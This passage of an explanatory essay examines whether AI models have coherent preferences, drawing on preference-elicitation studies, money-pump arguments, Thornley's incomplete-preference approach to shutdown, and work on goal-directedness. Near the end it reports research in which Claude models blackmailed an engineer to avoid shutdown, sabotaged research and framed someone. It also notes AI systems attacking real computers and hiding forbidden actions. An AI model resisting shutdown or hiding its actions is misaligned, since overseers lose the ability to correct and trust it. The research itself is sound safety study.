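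A model that always answers "A" may rank two options equal or may have no ranking of them. Only the second would violate completeness. Suppose GPT-4o prefers $3,100 to $3,000. If it ranks $3,000 and the car equal, it should also prefer $3,100 to the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,100 or the car, it could not be ranking the car equal to both amounts. Decision theorists call a lack of preference that persists after such a small improvement a preferential gap. The amounts in the experiment are too far apart to reveal one, and averaging over the orders records a gap as a tie. Letting models answer "no preference" would reveal a gap only if researchers also tried small improvements to one of the options.

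In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) directly challenge *Utility Engineering* by testing whether models choose an outcome at least as often when it improves. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variants of each, three with less of whatever made it attractive and three with more. They kept only the sets that GPT-5.5 reliably put in the intended order. Models then compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A series of win rates passes only if it never falls as the outcome improves, so even a single drop from 50% to 48% counts as a failure.

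| Model | Series that never fell, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These figures understate the models' coherence, because each series can fail at any of six steps. If every step had an independent 5% chance of a small drop, only 74% of series would pass, about the same as GPT-5.4 Mini's score with reasoning. The scores without reasoning are harder to attribute to occasional drops, since Nano's would require a drop at about one step in five.

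The comparison across sizes is stronger evidence against *Utility Engineering*. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues compared models as weak as Qwen2.5-0.5B with ones as strong as GPT-4o. Coherence may well improve over that range but stop improving among models that can all understand the question.

### Judging what a user wants

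An assistant that books a flight needs to use the user's preferences rather than its own. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a user wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel. They then asked the models for the same information in two ways.

Suppose a model judges that a user would pay at most $500 for a flight listed at $400, and at most $650 for another listed at $500. The first flight is worth $100 more to the user than it costs, and the second is worth $150 more. If the model is asked directly how much the price of the second flight could rise before the user had no preference between the two, it should answer $50.

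The researchers asked 300 such questions 15 times each and looked for the dollar values that best fitted all the average answers. Each item could take any value, so a poor fit could not come from wrong assumptions about what makes a flight attractive. They divided the questions into nine groups, by type of purchase and user description. For five of the six models, no single set of values fitted the answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set fitted in four of the groups. The remaining error averaged 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The models clearly favoured opposite offers under the two ways of asking in 2% to 13% of comparisons.

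Ford and colleagues assume that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, which ignores tight budgets. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and the experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show whether models are less consistent than people. For someone building a booking assistant, the reversals matter most, because the recommended hotel could depend on which question the programmer used.

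### The model or the character it plays

A consistent set of utilities may describe a character that a model is playing rather than the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce very different rankings, and the ranking measured without a persona instruction belongs to the assistant character that post-training gave it. Most users deal with that character, so its preferences still matter, but they are weaker evidence about what the same network would choose under a different prompt.

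Findings differ on how much a model's ranking depends on circumstances. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when the question was asked in seven languages, worded in several ways, or placed after long software logs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a model is deployed changes how it ranks countries. These findings could both be right, since a software log doesn't prompt a model to take on a different role, whereas a deployment context may.

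### Stated choices and action

Almost all of this evidence consists of answers to hypothetical questions. Besides asking models to choose between two options, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these answers are still only statements, which the models made without having to give anything up.

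Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities act as incentives. They had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations as competition entries. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two entries without seeing the promise.

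| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting entry |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A direct appeal to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better entries, since a direct appeal improved them. The promised outcome also affected their work, which got worse when the cause was harmful. Post-training against helping with harm could explain that effect, even if the models have no general tendency to work harder for outcomes they prefer.

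Preferences can affect behaviour without affecting effort, and an effect on effort may be unlikely in a system trained to do every task well. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The fitted utilities may therefore predict a model's advice and refusals reasonably well but its task performance poorly.

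## The argument that incoherent agents can be exploited

Since 2007, some AI safety researchers have argued that inconsistent preferences will disappear as AI becomes more capable, because they are costly to have. The argument has two premises:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, then in some situations the agent will choose a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.
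2. Advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies.

If both are true, advanced AI will choose as if it were maximising expected utility, however it works internally. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in papers from 2007 and 2008. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay for the online encyclopedia Arbital. Many who accept the argument go on to predict that advanced AI will seek power and resist shutdown.

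### Paying to go in circles

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a job candidate in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate will give up $500 of salary for one step up in rank, so they prefer full to associate and associate to assistant. But they prefer assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up for two steps. The dean charges $20 for each swap.

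| Swap | Total paid |
|---|---|
| Full for assistant | $20 |
| Assistant for associate | $40 |
| Associate for full | $60 |

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

A candidate who knows that these three offers are coming can avoid the loss. They would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave them a full professor and $60 poorer. They would rather be an assistant professor and $20 poorer, so they accept the first offer and refuse the second.

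Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) therefore presents a pump designed for people who plan ahead. In the dean's case, such a pump starts with an offer to let the candidate keep the full professorship for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to exchange it for the associate post, and after another refusal, for the assistant post. The talks end as soon as the candidate accepts an offer.

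At the last offer, the candidate would take the assistant post. They prefer the associate post to the assistant post, so they would accept the second offer. They prefer the full professorship minus $20 to the associate post, so they pay $20 at once for a contract they already hold. Refusing all three offers would have cost nothing. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers can make the loss exceed $1 million, as long as small payments never change the candidate's preferences.

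Cyclic preferences can also harm an agent when nobody is trying to exploit it. In an example that Yudkowsky takes from Omohundro, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ruling out cycles is not enough to establish the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected utility formula if and only if they meet four conditions, or axioms. Besides completeness and transitivity, these are:

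- **Independence:** if the agent prefers gamble X to gamble Y, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any probability p above 0 and below 1. Here pX + (1 − p)Z means a chance p of getting X and otherwise Z.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them.

The certainty effect violates independence. In Yudkowsky's example, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin flip decides whether they play.

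To exploit this, someone sets a switch to "$1 million" and announces the coin flip. Before the flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch to "$5 million". If the coin lets them play, they pay another penny to move it back. A player who foresaw the second payment would not make the first, but Gustafsson argues that other money pumps for independence work even against players who foresee their later choices.

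Even Gustafsson has only something close to a money pump for continuity. Someone who would never accept any risk of death in exchange for a prize violates continuity. They would pay a penny to remove any risk of death, whether it is 10% or one in a billion. Paying to remove such a small risk may seem excessive, but it is not a guaranteed loss.

If an agent violates one of the axioms, the theorem implies only that no utility function fits its preferences. Showing that the agent will lose something requires a separate argument, such as a money pump, with its own assumptions about how the agent plans and chooses.

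The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), checked the theorems people cite for the first premise and concluded that none of them states it. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to proving that agents must be coherent, and Yudkowsky calls it the real argument, as far as he understands it. Under the theorem, a policy that specifies an action for every possible observation is undominated by any other such policy if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible state a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot show that they have to be.

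### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, so that it prefers neither, even if a dollar is added to the egg.

The agent prefers the egg (A) to the same egg with a $1 fee (A-minus), but cannot compare the album (B) with either.

| Step | The agent holds | Someone offers | The agent may accept because |
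|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | it does not prefer A to B |
| 2 | B | A-minus | it does not prefer B to A-minus |

If the agent trades its egg for the album and then pays a dollar to trade back, it ends up with the egg it started with and a dollar less. But its preferences do not force it to accept either trade. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After trading the egg for the album, it will refuse to pay a dollar to trade back, because having the egg and a dollar less is worse than keeping the egg in the first place.

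Thornley also proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it plans ahead. Suppose the policy forbids an option because it is worse than A. Avoiding that option would go against the agent's preferences only if the agent then had to take something even worse. By transitivity, that would also be worse than A, so the policy would forbid it too. The agent could get stuck only if every remaining option were worse than A, and an agent that planned ahead would not have given up A for that.

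Suppose someone turns down $50 for an even chance of $200, loses, and is then offered $49. The original policy would forbid taking the $49, because it is worse than the $50 they turned down. After a commenter raised a similar case, Thornley restricted the policy to situations where the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option.

The job candidate cannot avoid exploitation this way, because to avoid paying the dean for a contract they already hold, they would have to refuse an offer they prefer to what they would get otherwise. The case against cyclic preferences is therefore much stronger than the case against incomplete ones.

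### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Yudkowsky answered in a comment on Thornley's post that he would swap two incomparable goods in whichever direction completed a money pump, and that an agent with no preference between them should not object. But an agent that follows the policy would object, because it keeps track of what it has given up.

Gustafsson has a stronger reply, a pump in which the agent's incomplete preferences force it to lose. It relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. An agent holding the album (B) can therefore rationally swap it for A-minus, because it can no longer keep A. But starting with A and ending with A-minus is irrational. Gustafsson assumes that any irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice, so the irrational choice must have been giving up A for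 B.

A rational agent must therefore keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A-minus and B. Gustafsson then constructs a series of offers in which an agent that follows this requirement and its own preferences must take a loss.

The policy violates separability, since it makes a choice depend on what the agent turned down earlier. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises the same objection to money pumps in general. Gustafsson defends separability as a principle of rationality and argues that sticking resolutely to a plan has problems of its own. But to predict how AI will behave, one has to show that advanced systems will ignore their past options, and Thornley sees no reason why they would. A commenter pointed out that remembering those options takes some memory, but nobody has shown that it would take a prohibitive amount.

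The requirement to keep A also seems too strict. Suppose someone has no preference between an apple and a banana, and taking the apple leaves a tiny chance that they will later swap it for a slightly worse banana. Under a requirement of this kind, they must take the better banana now. Another commenter on Thornley's post argued that this treats the two fruits as tied, so that the slightest risk decides between them. If the person instead has a preferential gap between the fruits, a tiny risk may not settle the choice.

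van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, studied cases in which a small change to one option fails to settle a choice. They found that such cases need not make rational choice impossible, and suggest that they would do so only if the preferences were complete.

### The pizza contract

An agent with preferential gaps might avoid every sure loss and still miss gains. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences. Wentworth had argued in 2019 that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies.

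In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too, but the pair cannot compare anchovy with either. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni.

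Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract that removes some of the vetoes at random. Suppose that in 100 cases, the pair starts with mushroom and is offered anchovy 60 times, starts with anchovy and is offered pepperoni 30 times, and already has pepperoni the other 10 times. David gives up his veto altogether, and John gives up his half the time.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
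| With both vetoes | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| With the contract | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Anchovy is as common as before, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom on 30 pizzas. Each man's average utility rises by 0.3. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and note that it may fail if the two men disagree about which offers are likely.

The dispute matters for safety because Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they remain useful but let people switch them off. An agent with a suitable preferential gap between carrying on and being switched off would have no reason to give anything up to prevent shutdown. If agents tend to complete their preferences, this safeguard could disappear.

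In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argued that John and David miss gains because they short-sightedly judge each trade by itself. Under Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent rules out any series of trades if another available series is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If the pair knows that an offer of pepperoni will follow, it accepts anchovy and then pepperoni, without a contract. If it doesn't know, missing the pepperoni is like failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won, and gives the pair no reason to change its preferences.

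A far-sighted designer or a training process might still complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. Thornley accepts this but shows that the benefit depends on which offers the agent will receive. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p and otherwise chooses B. Half the time, choosing B leads to an improved A, and the other half, choosing A leads to an improved B. The agent misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always 0.5, so making it always choose A, or always choose B, gains nothing.

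Thornley concedes a serious limitation, which is that an agent may be indifferent to losing the gap that keeps it safe. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist having that preference reversed, since it would then choose Y. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to protect the gap, because filling it only leads to choices the agent already finds acceptable.

### Petersen's proof

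Sami Petersen gave a more general answer in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, an agent considers all the plans still open to it and rules out any that is worse than another. It then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The second result answers Yudkowsky's objection that an agent also does badly if it forgoes free money.

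The proof assumes that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. It covers uncertain outcomes as well as known ones. If the agent re-plans at every step, the proof also requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition is unnecessary if the agent predicts its own later choices.

Remembering past choices might gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. After choosing A over B, an agent that follows Thornley's policy must act as if it prefers A to a slightly worse version of B. Petersen argues that following through on an arbitrary plan does not amount to acquiring a preference. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay at random. An observer can then predict where it will end up, even though the mule does not prefer hay to water.

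This reply is not enough when an agent faces options that it never considered when making its plan. Petersen proves that, in a class of such cases without chance events, some sets of options remain incomparable however many choices the agent makes.

The first premise therefore does not hold for every agent that no utility function fits. The proof does not show that training will produce agents that follow Petersen's rule, or that further training would preserve their gaps.

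### Whether anyone made the claim

Several commenters thought Thornley was attacking a position few people held. One said it was easy to imagine a powerful AI that violated the axioms only in some trivial matter, and that nobody had denied this. Others objected to the title, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is plainly about a kind of coherence.

Thornley replied that the target was the weaker claim that any agent departing from expected utility theory will choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation. An appendix quotes 14 papers, posts and discussions, several of which do state this claim. In 2008, for example, Omohundro wrote that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources without benefit. In his essay, Yudkowsky also links every departure from expected utility to a dominated strategy, though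 he says that his demonstrations are not proofs and that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute.

The commenters' complaint is a stronger objection to the title than to the argument. They are right that an agent with one trivial gap in its preferences would behave almost exactly like an expected utility maximiser. But as Thornley points out, an agent can have any number of gaps without choosing dominated strategies, and one with many gaps may behave quite differently.

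### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

The case for the second premise is that developers work hard to make systems capable, keep the best ones, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these efforts should gradually remove the weakness. The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that they would remove it entirely, because the drawbacks of complete protection may outweigh its benefits.

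An exploitable preference does no harm unless the relevant situation arises. Someone who wants to exploit an AI's cyclic preferences over a rare mineral must know about them and have some of the mineral to trade. A capable adversary may also have easier methods. Fraudsters usually profit by deceiving their victims, and traders by knowing more about the market. Having consistent preferences doesn't protect an agent against either method.

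Inconsistency can also waste resources when there is no adversary. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If the administrator funds the transplant instead of ten such machines, the hospital saves one life instead of 30 for the same money. An AI that managed a budget would often face choices like this, so developers would have a strong reason to correct the error.

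Yet organisations can succeed despite having preferences that could in principle be exploited. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are consistent. A new government may reverse its predecessor's priorities. Either the losses are small or the benefits of deciding this way outweigh them.

Bales identifies three costs of removing every inconsistency:

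- **Effort.** Developers could spend the same work on improving something else, such as the system's understanding of financial markets.
- **Computation.** Maximising expected utility exactly is intractable if the agent distinguishes finely between possible states of the world. A coarser description makes the calculation feasible but loses detail.
- **Changed goals.** Suppose an AI with cyclic preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, designs a successor without the cycle. If the successor prefers A to C, it may pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would consider worse than useless.

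These considerations support the weaker premise that development will push AI towards consistent choices in the situations it meets most often, especially where mistakes have serious consequences or adversaries are likely. The low rate of preference cycles that Mazeika and colleagues measured in the largest language models fits this prediction. There should be much less pressure to close preferential gaps, because an agent that remembers what it has turned down and plans ahead can keep them without losing anything.

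## From consistent choice to the pursuit of goals

The theorems about consistent choice allow a utility function to value anything. An advanced AI could therefore choose as if it were maximising expected utility without pursuing a goal in the world, such as making money, or gathering resources and resisting shutdown to reach one.

### The twitching robot

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, makes this point with a simple construction. Take any robot, and let h be everything that has happened so far. Define

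U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot gets a utility of 1 at every step by behaving as it would anyway, and no other behaviour could get more. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches is therefore a perfect maximiser of expected utility. Since every behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't predict anything about what a system will do if we know only that it maximises expected utility.

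The construction needs care if the robot can break. Suppose a truck will crush the robot after ten steps unless the robot moves aside on the tenth step, in which case it will run for 100 steps.

| Behaviour | One point for every correct twitch | Points stop after the first departure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep twitching | 10 | 10 |
| Move aside once, then twitch | 99 | 9 |

The twitching robot doesn't move aside, so only the second scoring rule describes it. A robot that chose its actions to maximise the first score would protect itself, and might also collect spare parts. So two utility functions can look almost the same even though one describes a harmless machine and the other gives a machine reason to resist shutdown.

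*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that a system will seem goal-directed whenever it is useful to model the system as maximising expected utility. We can predict many of a chess program's moves by assuming it is trying to win. The twitching robot's utility function doesn't help us predict its twitches, because we would have to know them all to write the function down.

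Shah argues only against inferring from a system's intelligence alone that it will have goals. He treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate argument.

### Outcomes and histories

The theorems rule out more behaviour if utility depends only on outcomes, meaning the state of the world at the end. In that case, the job candidate who pays the dean $60 and ends up with the original contract has lost out, provided that more money is better. If utility can depend on the whole history, the candidate may have enjoyed holding each contract for a while. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the similar case of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The traveller ends up with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them.

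Restricting utility to outcomes would exclude some reasonable preferences. A candidate who wants a fair win cares about how they win as well as who holds office. But if we allow every preference over histories, the twitching robot again counts as maximizing utility. So we need a further reason to think an AI will care mainly about outcomes before we can infer from its consistent choices that it will pursue goals.

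### Grace's reply

Grace, who wrote the essay for the research group AI Impacts, agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it can still make some behaviours more likely. An observer can always invent preferences that make an agent look coherent, but whether the agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change.

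Grace expects agents to become more goal-directed as they correct their inconsistencies. Such an agent will probably want much the same things as before, with less conflict between them. Few agents that start out wanting money or clicks would end up wanting to make a particular series of twitches. The agent will also waste less effort, much as a company gets further under one chief executive than under three who keep reversing each other's decisions.

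Grace herself has questioned this argument's assumption that an incoherent agent has a reason to become coherent. Suppose an agent treats an apple as worth exactly $1 in some trades and $2 in others. It may lose a dollar by buying at the higher price and selling at the lower one. But the trades it accepted imply that $1 is as good as $2, so it could conclude either that the trades were mistaken or that losing the dollar doesn't matter. People usually draw the first conclusion, and Grace guesses that other incoherent creatures often would too, but the theorems don't require it.

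Nor do they determine which preference should change. Imagine an assistant that needs a file to meet a deadline. It prefers asking for permission to taking the file without asking, taking the file to missing the deadline, and missing the deadline to bothering its user with a request. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle:

| Preference it reverses | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
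| Missing the deadline over asking | Ask, take the file, miss the deadline |
| Asking over taking the file | Take the file, miss the deadline, ask |
| Taking the file over missing the deadline | Miss the deadline, ask, take the file |

All three rankings are coherent, but only the second makes taking the file without permission the assistant's first choice. Becoming coherent could therefore make the assistant either more or less dangerous.

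One of Grace's examples may not involve any pressure. She describes a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, and expects it to settle on a price of about twelve. But like the agents with preferential gaps, it can stay indifferent across the whole range without being exploited if it remembers its earlier trades.

Grace doesn't claim that the force is strong. She notes that people still show the certainty effect after hundreds of thousands of years.

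### Where the pressure could come from

An agent might repair inconsistencies in its own preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what this would take. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to make fixing it a priority, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its preferences. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it mostly fails the last condition, although a model that helps to train its successor comes closer. Self-repair would remove the inconsistencies that make the agent lose something it values. It would extend across contexts only where they draw on something shared, such as a single budget.

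Training on long tasks gives a better reason than any coherence theorem to expect AI systems to act as if outcomes mattered. When the reward depends on the final result, training favours behaviour that reliably produces that result, whether or not the model notices inconsistencies in its own choices. Actions that don't contribute to the result earn nothing, and too many of them make the agent fail. If a task allows 50 steps and needs 40, an agent that spends 15 steps undoing its own work won't finish.

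But such training doesn't require one goal across all tasks. A model can earn full reward by beating its opponent in a game and by giving way to a customer who complains, because the two tasks are scored separately. It could also succeed through habits that work in each setting, without representing the outcome as a goal. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had very few cycles in their preferences, but that finding doesn't show which kind of pressure removed them.

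Developers and buyers favour AI systems that are useful to them. In another of Grace's examples, a user refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the user's AI then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI's preferences may be coherent, but the user would still want to replace it. Buyers want an assistant whose choices fit their own preferences. Because those preferences differ between buyers, this favours a system that can adopt whatever goal its user gives it.

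Competition could put stronger pressure on agents to have a lasting goal. If agents kept their earnings from one task to the next, those that wasted less would come to control more money. Even then, competition would favour agents that used resources effectively, whatever their final goals.

### Competence and world models

An assistant that can pursue many goals needs to know how the world responds to its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. Their theorem starts from how well an agent performs and does not assume that its preferences are rational.

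The agent receives a goal made up of several steps, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem then shows that someone who knows only how the agent acts under different goals can estimate p, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

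√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method relies on goals that offer a choice. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent's goal is to press it ten times after committing to one of two outcomes, and to achieve that outcome. The door must open either at most six times or more than six times. A competent agent picks "more than six", which has a 65% chance. If the dividing line is seven, it picks "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. The switch at seven suggests a probability of about 0.7, and more presses would give a more precise estimate.

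Even if the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the bound for a 50% event is 0.10 at 101 steps and 0.01 at 10,001 steps. But for a rare event, with a probability of 0.001, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. However, an agent that only has to reach its goal in the next step can act perfectly without its choices revealing any of the environment's transition probabilities.

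This result avoids the problem of the twitching robot because it concerns success at goals that somebody else sets. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage shows that an agent whose choices meet certain axioms acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. But an agent that succeeds at many long goals must have learned something true about its environment.

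The theorem does not establish what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. A world model could help an agent foresee that a shutdown would interrupt its task, but foreseeing this gives it no reason to resist unless it cares about finishing. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent sees only in part.

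### Whether trained dispositions carry across contexts

If training tends to give a model one set of aims for every situation, what it learns in one setting should show up in others. The best evidence on this concerns good conduct rather than the pursuit of goals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and the paper concluded that this had not prepared them for situations where they act through software tools.

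Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
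| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas while using about 1/28 as much text, even though the model only gave advice and never faced a dilemma itself. It also produced the best overall result on a broader set of automated tests, where training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

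In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about AIs that behave well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate tests, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Other results show that a disposition can depend heavily on context. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

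Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging picture of training at the same company. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often fails to generalise well and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

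*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports broader effects when AI agents designed the training. For ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But each method targeted a known problem, and the new tests mostly checked for that same problem in another form, so the results give less reason to expect good conduct in situations that nobody has thought to test.

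Explaining the reasons for good conduct to Claude seems to generalize better than showing it examples, but neither has given it the same disposition in every context. Training on many tasks therefore doesn't necessarily give a model one goal for all of them. A model whose behaviour varies with context could still have a single goal, since an agent might behave well only when it expects someone to check. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on close copies of a test makes misalignment harder to detect, because the model can pass the test without becoming much safer elsewhere.

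## Whether more capable models fail more randomly

When a capable AI system does something unintended, it may be consistently pursuing a wrong goal, as many warnings about advanced AI assume, or it may fail in a different way on each attempt. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. If this is true of AI, its failures should look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

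### The survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with 14 acquaintances who had backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held separately among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

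The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because their instructions mixed several questions: how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, whether the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and whether the entity avoids undermining itself. Someone who raises children, runs a business and plays the cello isn't maximising anything simple, but these pursuits need not undermine one another. Intelligent creatures can do more things, so raters may have ranked them low on coherence because their behaviour is varied rather than because they undermine themselves. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that raters may see actions they don't understand as incoherent, and a crow's actions are harder to understand than a sea anemone's.

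Even if coherence declines with intelligence, intelligent systems could still be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 90% to 30%, effectiveness still rises from 9 to 30. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly objected that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one without being more coherent.

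### Measuring the randomness of errors

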